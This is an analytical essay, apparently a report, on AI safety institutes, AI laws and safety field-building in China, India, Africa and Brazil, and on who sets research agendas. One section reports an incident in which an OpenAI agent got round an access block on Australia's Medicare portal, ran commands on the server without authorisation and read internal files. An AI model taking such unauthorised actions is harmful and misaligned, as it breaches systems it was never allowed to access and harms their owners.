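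CnAISDA may have had little to do with the change of tone. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, attributed the change to jumps in capability, incidents that served as "warning shots" and the automation of AI development. Singer and colleagues had earlier suggested, more hopefully, that a speech by Xi Jinping might reflect the influence of CnAISDA's experts. Both explanations could be true, because when a danger appears, officials consult the people who have warned about it for years.

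The framework is guidance, and SemiAnalysis found that it imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capabilities. A May 2026 policy goes further by requiring developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, The Standard reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world. TC260 laid some of the groundwork in an earlier 90-page report on agents that identified 11 threats, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

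That standard will be better evidence than CnAISDA of whether China has adopted the function of a safety institute. If companies have to pass a test of whether their agents stay within their permissions, and the regulator can block products that fail, China will have gone further than Britain at the fourth stage, through an arrangement very unlike the British institute. The framework's long list of risks will have had little effect if developers only have to declare that they comply.

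### India's institute and the African proposals

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre coordinates work at universities, research bodies and companies. Singer and colleagues compare this to the Canadian and French institutes, which also spread the work among existing organisations. They note that neither India nor France mentioned the danger of losing control of advanced AI when announcing their institutes. The IndiaAI Mission, the government programme behind India's institute, had already selected projects on bias, tools for auditing algorithms and machine unlearning (making a model forget particular data).

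India adopted the name "safety institute" for a body that focused on issues other than catastrophic risk. China's association did include catastrophic risk in its focus, but had no staff to study it.

| | Britain | China | India | African institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Operating | Operating as a network | Announced as a network | Proposal |
| Main task | Testing frontier models | Representing China abroad | Coordinating research on safe AI | Testing systems in African languages and settings |
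| Staff | Over 100 | None of its own in 2025 | Mostly at partner organisations | None |
| Money | £50 million a year at the start | No separate budget in 2025 | Part of about $2.5 million over five years | None |
| Who tests models | The institute | Some member organisations | Partner organisations | Nobody yet |

The IndiaAI Mission originally allocated 204.6 million rupees to all its safety work, 0.2 per cent of its total budget of about 104 billion. At the rate of its starting budget, the British institute would have spent that in about two weeks. Indian salaries are lower, partners have their own money and later budgets may be larger, but the sum would pay for research grants more easily than for a permanent team that can test each new model.

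India was also not among the ten initial members of the international network. No Indian office took part in the joint language test, although the test included Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak. So other governments produced official evidence about how models behave in Telugu before India's institute did.

India has an advantage in acting on what researchers find. The state runs or sponsors many of the large public systems on the ASTRA list, so a researcher who finds that an AI model wrongly stops people's benefits can report it to the agency that operates the system. The British institute has to persuade a private company, often an American one, to fix the problems it finds. An Indian institute that tested only public systems would do less than the British one, but officials could act on more of its findings.

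An African safety institute exists only as a proposal. Segun and colleagues included one in their 2025 African agenda, and Orembo made a fuller case for it a year later. She thinks it is unrealistic to build a sophisticated testing body in every African country, and suggests a regional one that would work through the African Union and build on its data policy framework and AI strategy. The design would include civil society groups because they often learn of harm long before it reaches formal reporting systems.

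Including legal-aid groups and patients' associations in an African institute's work would be a real adaptation of the British approach. British staff start with a model and look for what could go wrong. An African institute could instead start with complaints these groups have collected and trace them back to the system involved, which might lead it to a welfare system that offers no appeals.

Kenya already does a small part of a safety institute's work as a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Orembo calls this encouraging but says that Kenya still lacks the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems and test independently. She argues that countries outside the network also lose the chance to influence what it tests.

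Obtaining models may not be a major obstacle. Many of China's best models are free to download, as were those in the joint language test. A team in Nairobi or Hyderabad could test such models in Swahili or Telugu without permission, and could pay for access to many closed models after release. Special access matters most for testing closed models before release and for experiments that examine their inner workings. A new African institute would have little bargaining power to get such access, but 55 governments might have more if they agreed to buy only systems the institute had tested.

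Setting up an AI safety institute through the African Union would probably be slow. The Union adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, the treaty came into force in 2021, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025. On a similar schedule, an institute approved in 2027 would get its first director in 2033, after developers had replaced several generations of models.

Mimicry is also a clear risk. Donors and governments can easily pay for a launch, a logo and seats at international meetings, but an African institute with only these would resemble CnAISDA without its supporting laboratories. Andrews and colleagues recommend starting from a specific problem and building an organisation around what solves it. For example, five people at existing universities could test the medical chatbots that three health ministries plan to buy, in the languages their patients speak,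 and give each ministry the results before it signs a contract. If the ministries then changed their decisions, that would support the case for a larger institute much more than any founding document could.

### Brazil's AI bill and the European Act

Laws raise the same question, but the answer is easier to check because their clauses can be compared. Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, in December 2024, and the bill was still pending in the Chamber of Deputies at the end of 2025. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Both texts sort AI systems by risk and place the heaviest duties on high-risk uses, so Brazil's bill clearly borrowed the EU law's general form. They differ on two points that matter to people whom an AI system has turned down.

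| | EU AI Act | Brazil's bill, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging a decision | Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions | Article 6 gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation, a right to contest the decision and a right to human review |
| Assessing the impact | Article 27 requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights from public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Developers or deployers of high-risk systems generally have to assess their impact and publish the conclusions, apart from trade secrets |

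Brazil's AI bill differs less from European law than it seems to on the right to challenge automated decisions. Europeans can already contest some of these decisions and have a person step in, but this right comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and covers only decisions made solely by automated means. If a bank clerk seriously reviews the computer's recommendation, the right may not apply. Brazil's bill puts explanation, challenge and human review together in one law and extends them to recommendations and predictions, so a trader refused a loan could cite a single article.

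Brazil has already borrowed this safeguard once. Its 2018 data protection law, which follows the GDPR in many respects, let people ask for a human to review a fully automated decision. President Jair Bolsonaro's 2019 veto kept the right to a review but removed the requirement that a human do it, so a company could use another algorithm instead. Brazil thus lost much of the protection it had copied from Europe. The Senate's bill would restore human review for high-risk systems.

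The Brazilian bill makes larger changes to the European rule on impact assessments. Article 27 of the European Act would not normally cover a private employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants, although the Act places other duties on the employer and on the software's developer. Under the Brazilian bill, the same employer could have to assess the system's impact and publish the conclusions, which a trade union or journalist could then read without waiting for an official to act. The exception for trade secrets may be large, and the value of publication depends on whether anyone uses the conclusions.

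Brazil is better placed to adopt a foreign AI law than a country unfamiliar with similar rules. Its lawyers have worked with a strong consumer code since 1990, and consumer groups and public prosecutors can sue on behalf of many people at once. In 2021, a consumer organisation used existing law to win a case in a São Paulo court against a metro operator whose cameras had analysed passengers' faces to gauge their reactions to advertisements. By the reasoning of Berkowitz and colleagues, such familiarity should make a borrowed AI law more effective.

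The bill doesn't guarantee that a regulator will have the staff to enforce it. The Senate's text gives the coordinating role to the national data protection authority, which would have to work with each sector's regulators to supervise hospitals, banks, police forces and technology companies. To check enforcement once the law applied, researchers could follow a few hundred people who asked for human review of an AI decision and record how many got an answer, how long it took and how often the reviewer changed the result. If reviewers almost never overturned a decision, even when applicants showed that the data were wrong, the right to review would have little practical effect.

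## Training, funding and who chooses the research questions

A right to human review would do little for Brazilians without trained reviewers, and a safety institute in Nairobi would need staff who can test models. Where such people are scarce, someone has to recruit, train and pay them and give them a place to work, which is called field-building. Foreign donors fund much of this work in Africa and Latin America, so a programme can train excellent local researchers while people on another continent choose their research questions.

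### From a first meeting to a job

Local organisers have the most freedom when they recruit. AI Safety Hub Nigeria plans student-led groups at four to six universities in its first year and explains AI safety through Nigerian scenarios. The groups will also help students apply to programmes abroad, and the hub is seeking formal ties with several, including MATS, an American research training programme.

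Organisers can also choose the curriculum, but writing a course takes months and existing ones are often free. AI Safety Nepal planned a five-week fellowship around an existing textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, and left local questions to the discussions and final projects. The ILINA Program, which trains African researchers, wrote its own 12-week seminar for 2025. Abungu told participants in *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* that the course had no specific jurisdictional focus but would refer most often to the United States and the European Union. Only one reading in the nine weeks on AI governance has "Global South" in its title, and it is an optional one that Abungu co-wrote. The focus on the US and EU is defensible, since most of the rules for frontier AI were American or European, but a student could finish those nine weeks able to explain Article 53 of the EU's AI Act without having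 studied any African statutes.

Mentoring is harder to adapt because mentors supervise what they know, and few people outside the established centres have experience of AI safety research. A programme that lasts long enough can produce its own mentors. The university FGV reported that two past participants in Condor Camp, a Brazilian programme, returned for a later edition, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator.

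Stipend size, which depends mainly on donors, affects who can afford to take part. The ILINA Program (2024) offered each fellow $3,500. The 2026 listing, *Junior Research Fellowship*, which has AI-generated text, offers $5,000 for a longer project. Both stipends come to about $14 an hour if only the minimum project hours are counted. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the ILINA Program asks donors for enough to pay $12,000, to match fellowships elsewhere. It was still $79,950 short of its goal.

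A host university can keep a field going after a grant ends because it awards degrees and employs teachers. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative leads the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund the hub. Its *About the Hub* lists places in Cape Town for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, and planned honours courses.

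When students look for jobs, employers decide which skills are worth having. ILINA's early alumni went on to programmes such as the research fellowship at GovAI, a British institute for AI governance. A Kenyan who wants that fellowship has good reason to study what GovAI studies, even if nobody at ILINA suggests it. Local control over research questions therefore tends to weaken as a student moves from the first meeting to a career, unless universities and ministries at home also hire.

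### Condor Camp in Brazil

Condor Camp brought Brazilian students together to discuss existential risks. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $301,197 for it, and later another of $652,465 (Open Philanthropy, *Condor Camp*). In 2023, a Brazilian who had worked on the camp for about a year published an account of AI safety field-building in low- and middle-income countries. It drew on that experience and on conversations with dozens of organisers elsewhere. The author called it a rough first draft, and it is best read as testimony about that time.

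The account divides the period into three phases. In the first, which lasted until November 2022, money was easy to get, even for experiments in new countries, and bright generalists could start a project without knowing much about AI. They usually presented AI as one of several threats to future generations, along with pandemics and nuclear war. This argument was poorly received where poverty was a more obvious emergency, and many organisers became reluctant to use it. In the author's experience, it worked better to point to COVID-19, an unlikely event that had disrupted the schools, hospitals and incomes of people already alive.

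The second phase began when FTX collapsed in November 2022. One large source of money disappeared, other funders slowed down, and separate scandals over racism and sexual harassment damaged effective altruism's reputation. The author heard from people in Brazil, India and Mexico that professors and other experts were warning newcomers that AI safety work resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. A Brazilian student might know of only one AI safety group, and so could not check such a warning against other groups nearby as a student in California could. Organisers in poorer countries were also more likely to be helping with their families' bills, and some had left for other work by the time new grants arrived.

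In the third phase, from March 2023, ChatGPT and a widely publicised open letter made extreme risks from AI easier to discuss. Many other groups also wanted to advise governments, so an official who met a badly prepared team could turn to another. The author recommended starting with a small study group and asking experienced people for criticism before approaching policymakers. Todd's advice on China is similar.

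The author's most uncomfortable claim is that some people who emigrated for fellowships after hearing the arguments for AI safety ended up helping companies build more capable models. The author offers only anecdotes, and notes that the line between safety work and capabilities work is often unclear. But the claim is plausible, because both kinds of work use the same skills. A programme could check by recording where its alumni work after three years, and how many are making models safer, making them more capable or doing neither.

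Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa* reports that 4 per cent of its Brazilian alumni held AI safety positions, 23 per cent had done research and 25 per cent were building the community. About six times as many alumni were recruiting or supporting others as had found a job in the field, which suggests that few jobs were available. At the latest camp, 82 per cent of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar outcomes without it, but people who have just enjoyed a camp are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence of the camp's effect.

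In November 2024 the team used the model in South Africa, where 24 people attended a week-long camp. The reported cost was about $61,000, or $2,500 a person, although the listed items add up to about $66,400. Eight participants later applied for entry-level positions; all passed the first screening and two got further. Six participants started the first university groups on AI safety at Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

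Fifteen participants saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field before the camp, and eight did afterwards. The number worried about funding rose from five to ten. Condor Camp had planned $8,000 in grants for projects after the camp, but its spending list doesn't include them. One organiser left during the project, and the South African partners took on more of the operations.

The Brazilian camp has since wound down. Almost a million dollars in grants had paid for training students and some of their teachers, but had not created a lasting institution in Brazil. The AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, has also wound down. The ILINA Program had named it as one of the places its alumni went next, so the closure took an opportunity away from researchers in Kenya too. A young field can therefore depend on fragile programmes in other regions as well as on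 distant donors.

### Nairobi and Cape Town

The ILINA Program started with in-person seminars in Nairobi and online ones for the rest of Africa. In 2024 its subjects included AI, animal welfare and pandemics, a mix that comes from effective altruism. The 2026 fellowship focuses on AI and global catastrophic risks, and is remote apart from occasional in-person meetings.

AI Safety South Africa ran the first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can work together when their interests differ. The programme had money for six fellows when it began looking for donors, and it eventually had ten fellows. About one applicant in a hundred got a place, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

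| | Condor Camp South Africa, 2024 | ILINA fellowship, 2026 | Cooperative AI fellowship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 students | Early-career African researchers | 10 fellows from eight countries |
| Length | One week | Three months of seminars, then four of project work | Three months |
| Money | About $2,500 a person | $5,000 stipend | About $20,500 a person, including a stipend of about $9,400 |
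| Subjects | Introductions to alignment and governance | AI policy, law, misuse and technical safety | Multi-agent safety, gradual disempowerment, AI for human cooperation |

A fellow in Cape Town cost about eight times as much as a place at the camp, but got three months of supervised research. The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors, from institutions that include Google DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon University and the universities of Toronto and Washington. None of the mentors is at an African university, although research managers in Cape Town supported the fellows day to day.

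The programme's aims explain why only two of the eight countries are African. AI Safety South Africa wanted to give African talent a way into the field, but it also wanted to make Cape Town a cheaper alternative to centres in Britain and the United States, and to help researchers who struggle to get visas for those countries. A Swiss or Chinese fellow serves the aim of providing a cheaper alternative as well as a Sudanese one does. An African centre could achieve that aim without employing many Africans or studying anything in Africa.

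The fellowship's research included a tool for testing whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion, a benchmark for when an agent should share private information, and work on how similar agents might come to cooperate. More than 80 guests attended the closing event. The fellowship ended too recently to show much about its effect on careers, but AI Safety South Africa says it had previously helped at least ten people decide to move into AI safety careers, including a software engineer at the training organisation BlueDot Impact.

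### A network that starts from systems in use

On 20 February 2026, research groups launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit. Its founding partners are Digital Futures Lab in India, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, described the network's purpose as field-building among civil society groups in the Global South, though the network does not train anyone directly.

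Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for models in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harm, to support better incident reports
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, with work on labour markets
- evaluations of AI tools for health workers

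Aneja, like Orembo, doubts that every country will soon have its own safety institute. She wants groups close to AI users to find the risks a laboratory would miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of languages in which the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water". A model that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

Outsiders have some influence on the network. An official of the Indian government's AI programme said that his team had discussed the idea with the founders months earlier, and Microsoft offered infrastructure and data. Both may be useful partners, but a network that evaluates AI for Indian hospitals might one day have to criticise the government's systems or Microsoft's. On a more practical point, Balaraman Ravindran, of the Madras centre, said that with so many AI safety networks starting at once,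 they would need to coordinate instead of competing.

### Academic dependency and extraversion

Social scientists worried about who chooses research questions long before AI safety existed. In *Scientific Dependence in Africa Today* (1990), the Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji compared colonial science to the colonial economy. Colonies exported raw materials that European factories turned into goods, and researchers collected facts in the colonies that scholars in Europe turned into theories. Hountondji argued that African research remained "extraverted" after independence. Scholars still depended on foreign libraries and equipment, wrote for foreign readers and took up questions that mattered to those readers.

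Syed Farid Alatas, a Malaysian sociologist, describes a related condition in *Academic Dependency and the Global Division of Labour in the Social Sciences* (2003). He argues that scholarship in some countries develops in response to scholarship in a few others, mainly the United States, Britain and France. He lists six kinds of dependence, which can serve as a checklist for the African programmes.

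| Dependence on | Evidence from the programmes |
|---|---|
| Foreign ideas | A foreign foundation's objectives set the main topics in Cape Town, and most of ILINA's 2025 readings on governance were Western |
| Foreign publishers and journals | AI Safety South Africa cites papers at NeurIPS, a leading international conference, as signs of success |
| Foreign teaching technology | The American company Lambda gave computing power to the Cape Town fellowship |
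| Foreign aid for research and teaching | Foreign donors paid for most of the work |
| Foreign institutions' investment in local education | Little sign of it, since African organisations run the programmes |
| Foreign demand for local skills | Participants applied for posts at GovAI and Anthropic |

Five of the six tests apply at least partly, but a Norwegian or Portuguese AI laboratory might also fail several of them. Its researchers publish at the same conferences, and many would like to work at an American company. The checklist is most useful on money and the choice of topic, where it distinguishes African programmes from small research communities in general.

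The Cape Town fellowship's topics fit the theory closely. AI Safety South Africa wrote in its proposal that fellows would work in line with the Cooperative AI Foundation's research objectives, and that one aim was to channel talent into areas the foundation had identified. A separate track was for funders who wanted to support other subjects. AI Safety South Africa also hoped to "shape the African AI safety research agenda". The fellowship could do that by training people who later set their own questions, but the first cohort mostly worked on an existing agenda.

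The ILINA Program has changed the research topics it offers junior fellows. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* listed six research areas in AI governance. One was any idea from a collection by Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Another was how to get governments in the Global South to worry more about existential risks, which assumes that these governments have the wrong priorities and that researchers should correct them. A year later, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* listed seven areas, three of them explicitly about Africa or the Global South. Fellows could study what African AI policy should contain, what a country that borrows from EU law should change, or how AI might cause harm in the Global South in particular.

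The new list still requires policy advice to fit "AI safety objectives", and its project on Southern harms focuses especially on harm that would not occur without frontier AI. A welfare system without appeals would probably fall outside it. But the programme changed its list while relying on the same kind of donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $369,000 for ILINA from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded Skype, to be paid through a charity in Berkeley. This was about 1 per cent of the total recommended in that round. The money was for "general support", so it was not tied to a research topic.

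The fund's selection process is also some evidence against the view that one narrow community was paying for its own interests. Twelve evaluators advised Tallinn. Some belonged to a fairness track, including Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, whose review had found AI safety broader than its reputation. That track accounted for $79,000 of the funding recommended for ILINA. However, most of the nine evaluators who agreed to be named work in the United States and Britain, and an organisation that hopes for another grant may choose subjects that people like them favour, even if nobody asks it to.

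A programme's influence on research questions is hard to see in a grant record. One way to detect it would be to ask applicants for their three most important research questions before they read the programme's list, then compare these with the projects they complete. If most of them drop their original questions, moving for example from automated exam marking in Nigeria to EU law, the programme is changing what they study. It might be right to do so, since beginners often choose questions that nobody can answer. The fellows could say whether they changed their minds or switched only to get funding.

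The Cape Town fellows took their topics from abroad, but some of them worked on theory and designed methods, the stages that Hountondji said Europe kept for itself. The Global South network chose its own projects, yet Aneja also wants it to show technology companies what happens when people use their products. If Indian and Kenyan groups collect the test questions and a company in Seattle decides what the results mean, the network will be exporting raw material in Hountondji's sense. This is less likely with its project on government purchasing, because ministries in the region could use the findings themselves.

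An African institute can also set the research questions. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a three-month fellowship for four researchers who hold or are studying for doctorates at southern African universities. They help to develop the institute's own Just AI Framework of Inquiry. The fellows are still working on someone else's framework, but the institute is closer to them and easier to argue with. Many scholars are also interested in starting from African ideas. The selection report for *African Fellowships for Research in Indigenous and Alternative Knowledges (AFRIAK) 2026* records 662 applications, though the programme covers far more than AI.

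### Whether there is another way to start

The strongest reply to the dependency argument is that outside money and mentors may be the only way to begin. A country without AI safety researchers has nobody to supervise new ones, and a university is unlikely to create a post in a subject that none of its staff teach. AI Safety South Africa received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and about $134,000 from the British AI Security Institute for research on evaluation. If it had refused both, Cape Town would probably have had less AI safety research, including on African topics.

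*Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* disputes that money is the main obstacle. A weekend research event in Bogotá attracted 179 applicants and cost only $104 per participant, but the organisers ran short of time. Time depends partly on money, though, because a salary lets someone spend all week on the work, which a volunteer cannot do. The low cost also reflects the limits of a weekend event, which can show that people are interested but doesn't fund any of them to spend a year on a project.

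Outside money can be necessary at first and still do harm, depending on its terms. A grant for general support lets the organisation change its topics, as ILINA did, while a grant for a named research area does not. Several donors are safer than one, as the collapse of FTX showed. A foreign mentor could share supervision with a local academic, who would then know enough to supervise the next student alone.

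Researchers could also share computing power. In February 2026, staff from ILINA and AI Safety South Africa moderated a discussion on safe AI in Africa. There, Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town announced an African Compute Initiative to give researchers at African universities access to powerful chips, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). The two programmes invite people who don't share their priorities. At the same session, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, accepted that some scientists should study AI that escapes control, but argued that the existential threats to Africa were the immediate threats to democracy, social harmony and human agency.

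African machine-learning researchers took up the same problem later that year at the Deep Learning Indaba, their main annual gathering. Nigatu (2026), in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, reports on a workshop she helped organise there. Participants thought debates about AI sovereignty focused too much on who owns data and should also cover computing, policy, funding and the production of knowledge. They also wanted local communities to receive direct economic benefits.

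They disagreed about how to achieve this. Some pointed to the progress of China and India, while panellists warned that this progress had harmed people and the environment. Some wanted African businesses and investors to replace the West as the main source of money. Others preferred slower, community-led growth and asked for patience with it. Nigatu doubts that collecting data in African languages is enough, and calls it "borderline theatrical" if Africans have no say in what the research is for.

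The workshop's best evidence came from the African AI Atlas, a project that searched beyond the usual online collections and found 7.5 times more African data than they contained. Researchers who used only those collections would have concluded that the additional data did not exist. Nigatu argues that Western norms for good training data lead people to discard much of what Africans produce under poor connections and power cuts. Some of this data may be too noisy to train a model, but researchers have to find it before they can check.

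Nigatu's laboratory is in Dublin and depends on grants from foundations such as Luminate and MacArthur, so Western money does not always prevent criticism of Western influence. African money would not guarantee independence either. A Kenyan bank might pay for a fellowship on Swahili chatbots but be much less willing to fund a study of how its own software rejects market traders.

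## The risks of making a research agenda too local

Over-localisation means adapting a research agenda so far that it leaves out shared risks, produces results that can't be compared with other work, or cuts researchers off from the wider field. A Kenyan team with its own money and full control over its questions could still make this mistake. It might study only the systems that Kenyan ministries use, test them in ways nobody else does, and lose touch with researchers who work on the same failures elsewhere. Critics have written much more about the opposite mistake, copying a foreign agenda unchanged, so some of the evidence here is thin.

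### Dangers that begin elsewhere

Researchers who build an agenda from local cases tend to leave out harms that have not happened yet and harms that start in another country. For example, the African risk list omits biological attacks, and ASTRA, the Indian list, omits superintelligence.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that poorer countries can't afford to leave such risks to others. The Canadian think tank CIGI published the paper, and Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they thought likely within five to ten years. They connect these systems to weaknesses that many countries in the Global South already have. (They leave China and Singapore out of that group.)

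| Harm | Existing weakness | How more capable AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer economies | Growth that depends on cheap labour and exports | Foreign firms automate the work and bring it home |
| Deadlier wars | Frequent armed conflict | Outside powers supply autonomous weapons, which also get cheaper |
| Lasting dictatorship | Corrupt courts, underfunded civil society, poorly enforced privacy laws | Software agents watch dissidents without a break, and machines don't disobey out of conscience |
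| Manipulation | High trust in technology, less schooling | Chatbots know more about each user and talk more naturally |
| Cultural subordination | Cultures with less global influence | Governments and firms everywhere rely on models with Western norms |
| Mass death | None needed | A system pursues goals that conflict with human survival |

Abungu and colleagues' argument is strongest on war, because they can point to things that already happen. They mention accusations that foreign governments, including those of Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, have sent drones and other arms to the sides fighting in Sudan. An armed group therefore doesn't need its own laboratory to get AI weapons. The case is weakest on manipulation. The paper takes its literacy figure for sub-Saharan Africa from a safari company's website. One survey did find more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa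 than in richer countries, but people who trust a technology are not necessarily easy to deceive.

Abungu and colleagues also doubt that a country could protect itself alone. If it blocked a dangerous model, people could still reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The country could restrict the computing power that runs the model, but the data centres might be abroad. They therefore want governments to act while companies are still developing these systems, by appointing expert groups on highly capable AI, covering it in national policy, and forming coalitions to press the companies and Western governments. They don't show how much leverage such a coalition would have. Abungu, Malonza and Adan had already taken up that problem in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023).

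### An American agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into a government system in Australia, which had neither built nor bought the agent. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system.

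When the Medicare portal blocked access to some information, OpenAI's agent found a way round the block. OpenAI later explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation, and apologises.

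OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed it the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness four days later. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

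An agenda limited to the AI that Australian agencies use would have missed this danger. ASTRA's method would probably miss it in India too, since it starts from AI inside public systems and this agent came from outside. The breach shows that failures cross borders. It doesn't show that they do more harm in poorer countries, because it was a single incident that did little damage, and Australia is a rich country with a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre.

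A defender of local agendas could answer that the weak points were Australian, since the portal was dated and the email sat unread for a day and a half. Fixing these problems doesn't require alignment research, and would also help against human hackers. But Australians couldn't retrain the agent, and they depended on OpenAI to tell them about the breach. Their government now plans rules for the companies as well. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise firms that don't rapidly report incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company would support mandatory reporting.

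Division of labour is a more persuasive defence. A country with ten AI researchers may well do more good by having most of them test the AI used in local clinics and welfare systems, while much larger groups elsewhere work on alignment. The country would still need one or two people who could read an email like OpenAI's, work out what else the agent might have done, and advise the government on what to demand.

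### Who works on the general questions

The organiser of an AI safety panel might invite a researcher from Nairobi to speak about Kenya and one from Oxford to speak about AI in general. Each invitation is reasonable, but after several years of them, the researcher from Nairobi is known as an expert on Kenya, while the one from Oxford is known for theories that apply everywhere.

Well-meant arguments for inclusion can encourage an agenda that is too local. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that richer countries should include the Global South partly because it can teach them about informal economies and about cultural and linguistic bias. That is a good reason to invite people, but it means inviting them as experts on where they live.

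There is little evidence of how often this happens in AI safety, and nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about it or compared their publication topics by region. The nearest publication data come from social science, where Andrés Castro Torres and Diego Alburez-Gutierrez examined more than half a million articles in 2022. Articles about the global North were less likely than those about the global South to name the country in their titles, so a reader could easily assume that a finding about Americans applied to people in general. Yong and colleagues found a similar pattern in English-only papers on the safety of language models.

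These counts show how authors label their work, not whether anyone steered them away from a subject. There are also counterexamples. The fellows in Cape Town worked on cooperation between AI agents, and Abungu and Iradukunda wrote about the most advanced systems, although both were studying at universities in Britain or the United States at the time.

At India's AI summit in February 2026, Kalika Bali, a principal researcher at Microsoft, challenged the idea that AI's poor understanding of other societies is "primarily a 'Global South problem'", according to Outlook Business' *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality* (2026). She thinks the division into North and South implies that Southern societies have characteristics that Northern ones lack. In her view, nothing needs to be done only for the South, because whatever researchers build has to work for the whole world.

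She said that caste, her main example, matters more to her as an Indian than race does, and that most Western models understand little about it. A test for caste bias would be useful outside India too, because people take caste with them when they emigrate. Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, and an employer there who uses AI to screen applicants needs that test as much as one in Chennai.

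Researchers can avoid being confined to local topics by using local material to answer general questions. A study that counts how often a model fails to refuse harmful requests in Hausa informs Hausa speakers about a risk. If the study also checks whether the model recognised the requests as harmful, it tests a theory about how safety training works in any language. A study doesn't have to do this if its only aim is to make one clinic safer.

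### Results that nobody can compare

Suppose two countries each write their own 100-question safety test for a medical chatbot. The same model gives safe answers to 90 per cent of the questions in country A and 70 per cent in country B. The scores alone don't show whether the model is less safe in B's language, B's questions are harder, or B's graders are stricter.

Now suppose both countries use the same 60 questions, carefully translated, and each writes only its other 40. Country B also tests a second model, Y. All the figures are invented.

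| | Shared questions (60) | Local questions (40) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X in country A | 54 (90%) | 36 (90%) | 90 |
| Model X in country B | 51 (85%) | 19 (48%) | 70 |
| Model Y in country B | 48 (80%) | 30 (75%) | 78 |

The totals for model X still differ by 20 points, but only 3 of those points come from the shared questions and 17 come from the local ones. X therefore does nearly as well in B as in A on the shared questions. It does badly on the questions from B's own experts, either because those questions are hard or because it lacks information about local conditions. Model Y gets 75 per cent of the local questions right, so they are not impossibly hard. A hospital in B should probably choose Y, although X is slightly ahead on the shared questions.

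Sixty questions are too few to measure small differences reliably. If the questions are a random sample of those that patients might ask, the 5-point difference between A and B has a margin of error of about 12 points either way and could easily be due to chance. With 600 shared questions, the margin would fall to about 4 points. The two countries would also need common grading rules and some graders who could mark replies from both.

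This problem has already limited real tests. Singapore's red-teaming exercise covered local harms but allowed no comparison between languages. The safety institutes' joint test allowed that comparison but was weaker on local harms. Bali wants universal protocols and benchmarks that work across cultures, and says these require attention to diverse perspectives. A shared core with local additions is one way to provide both comparability and local coverage.

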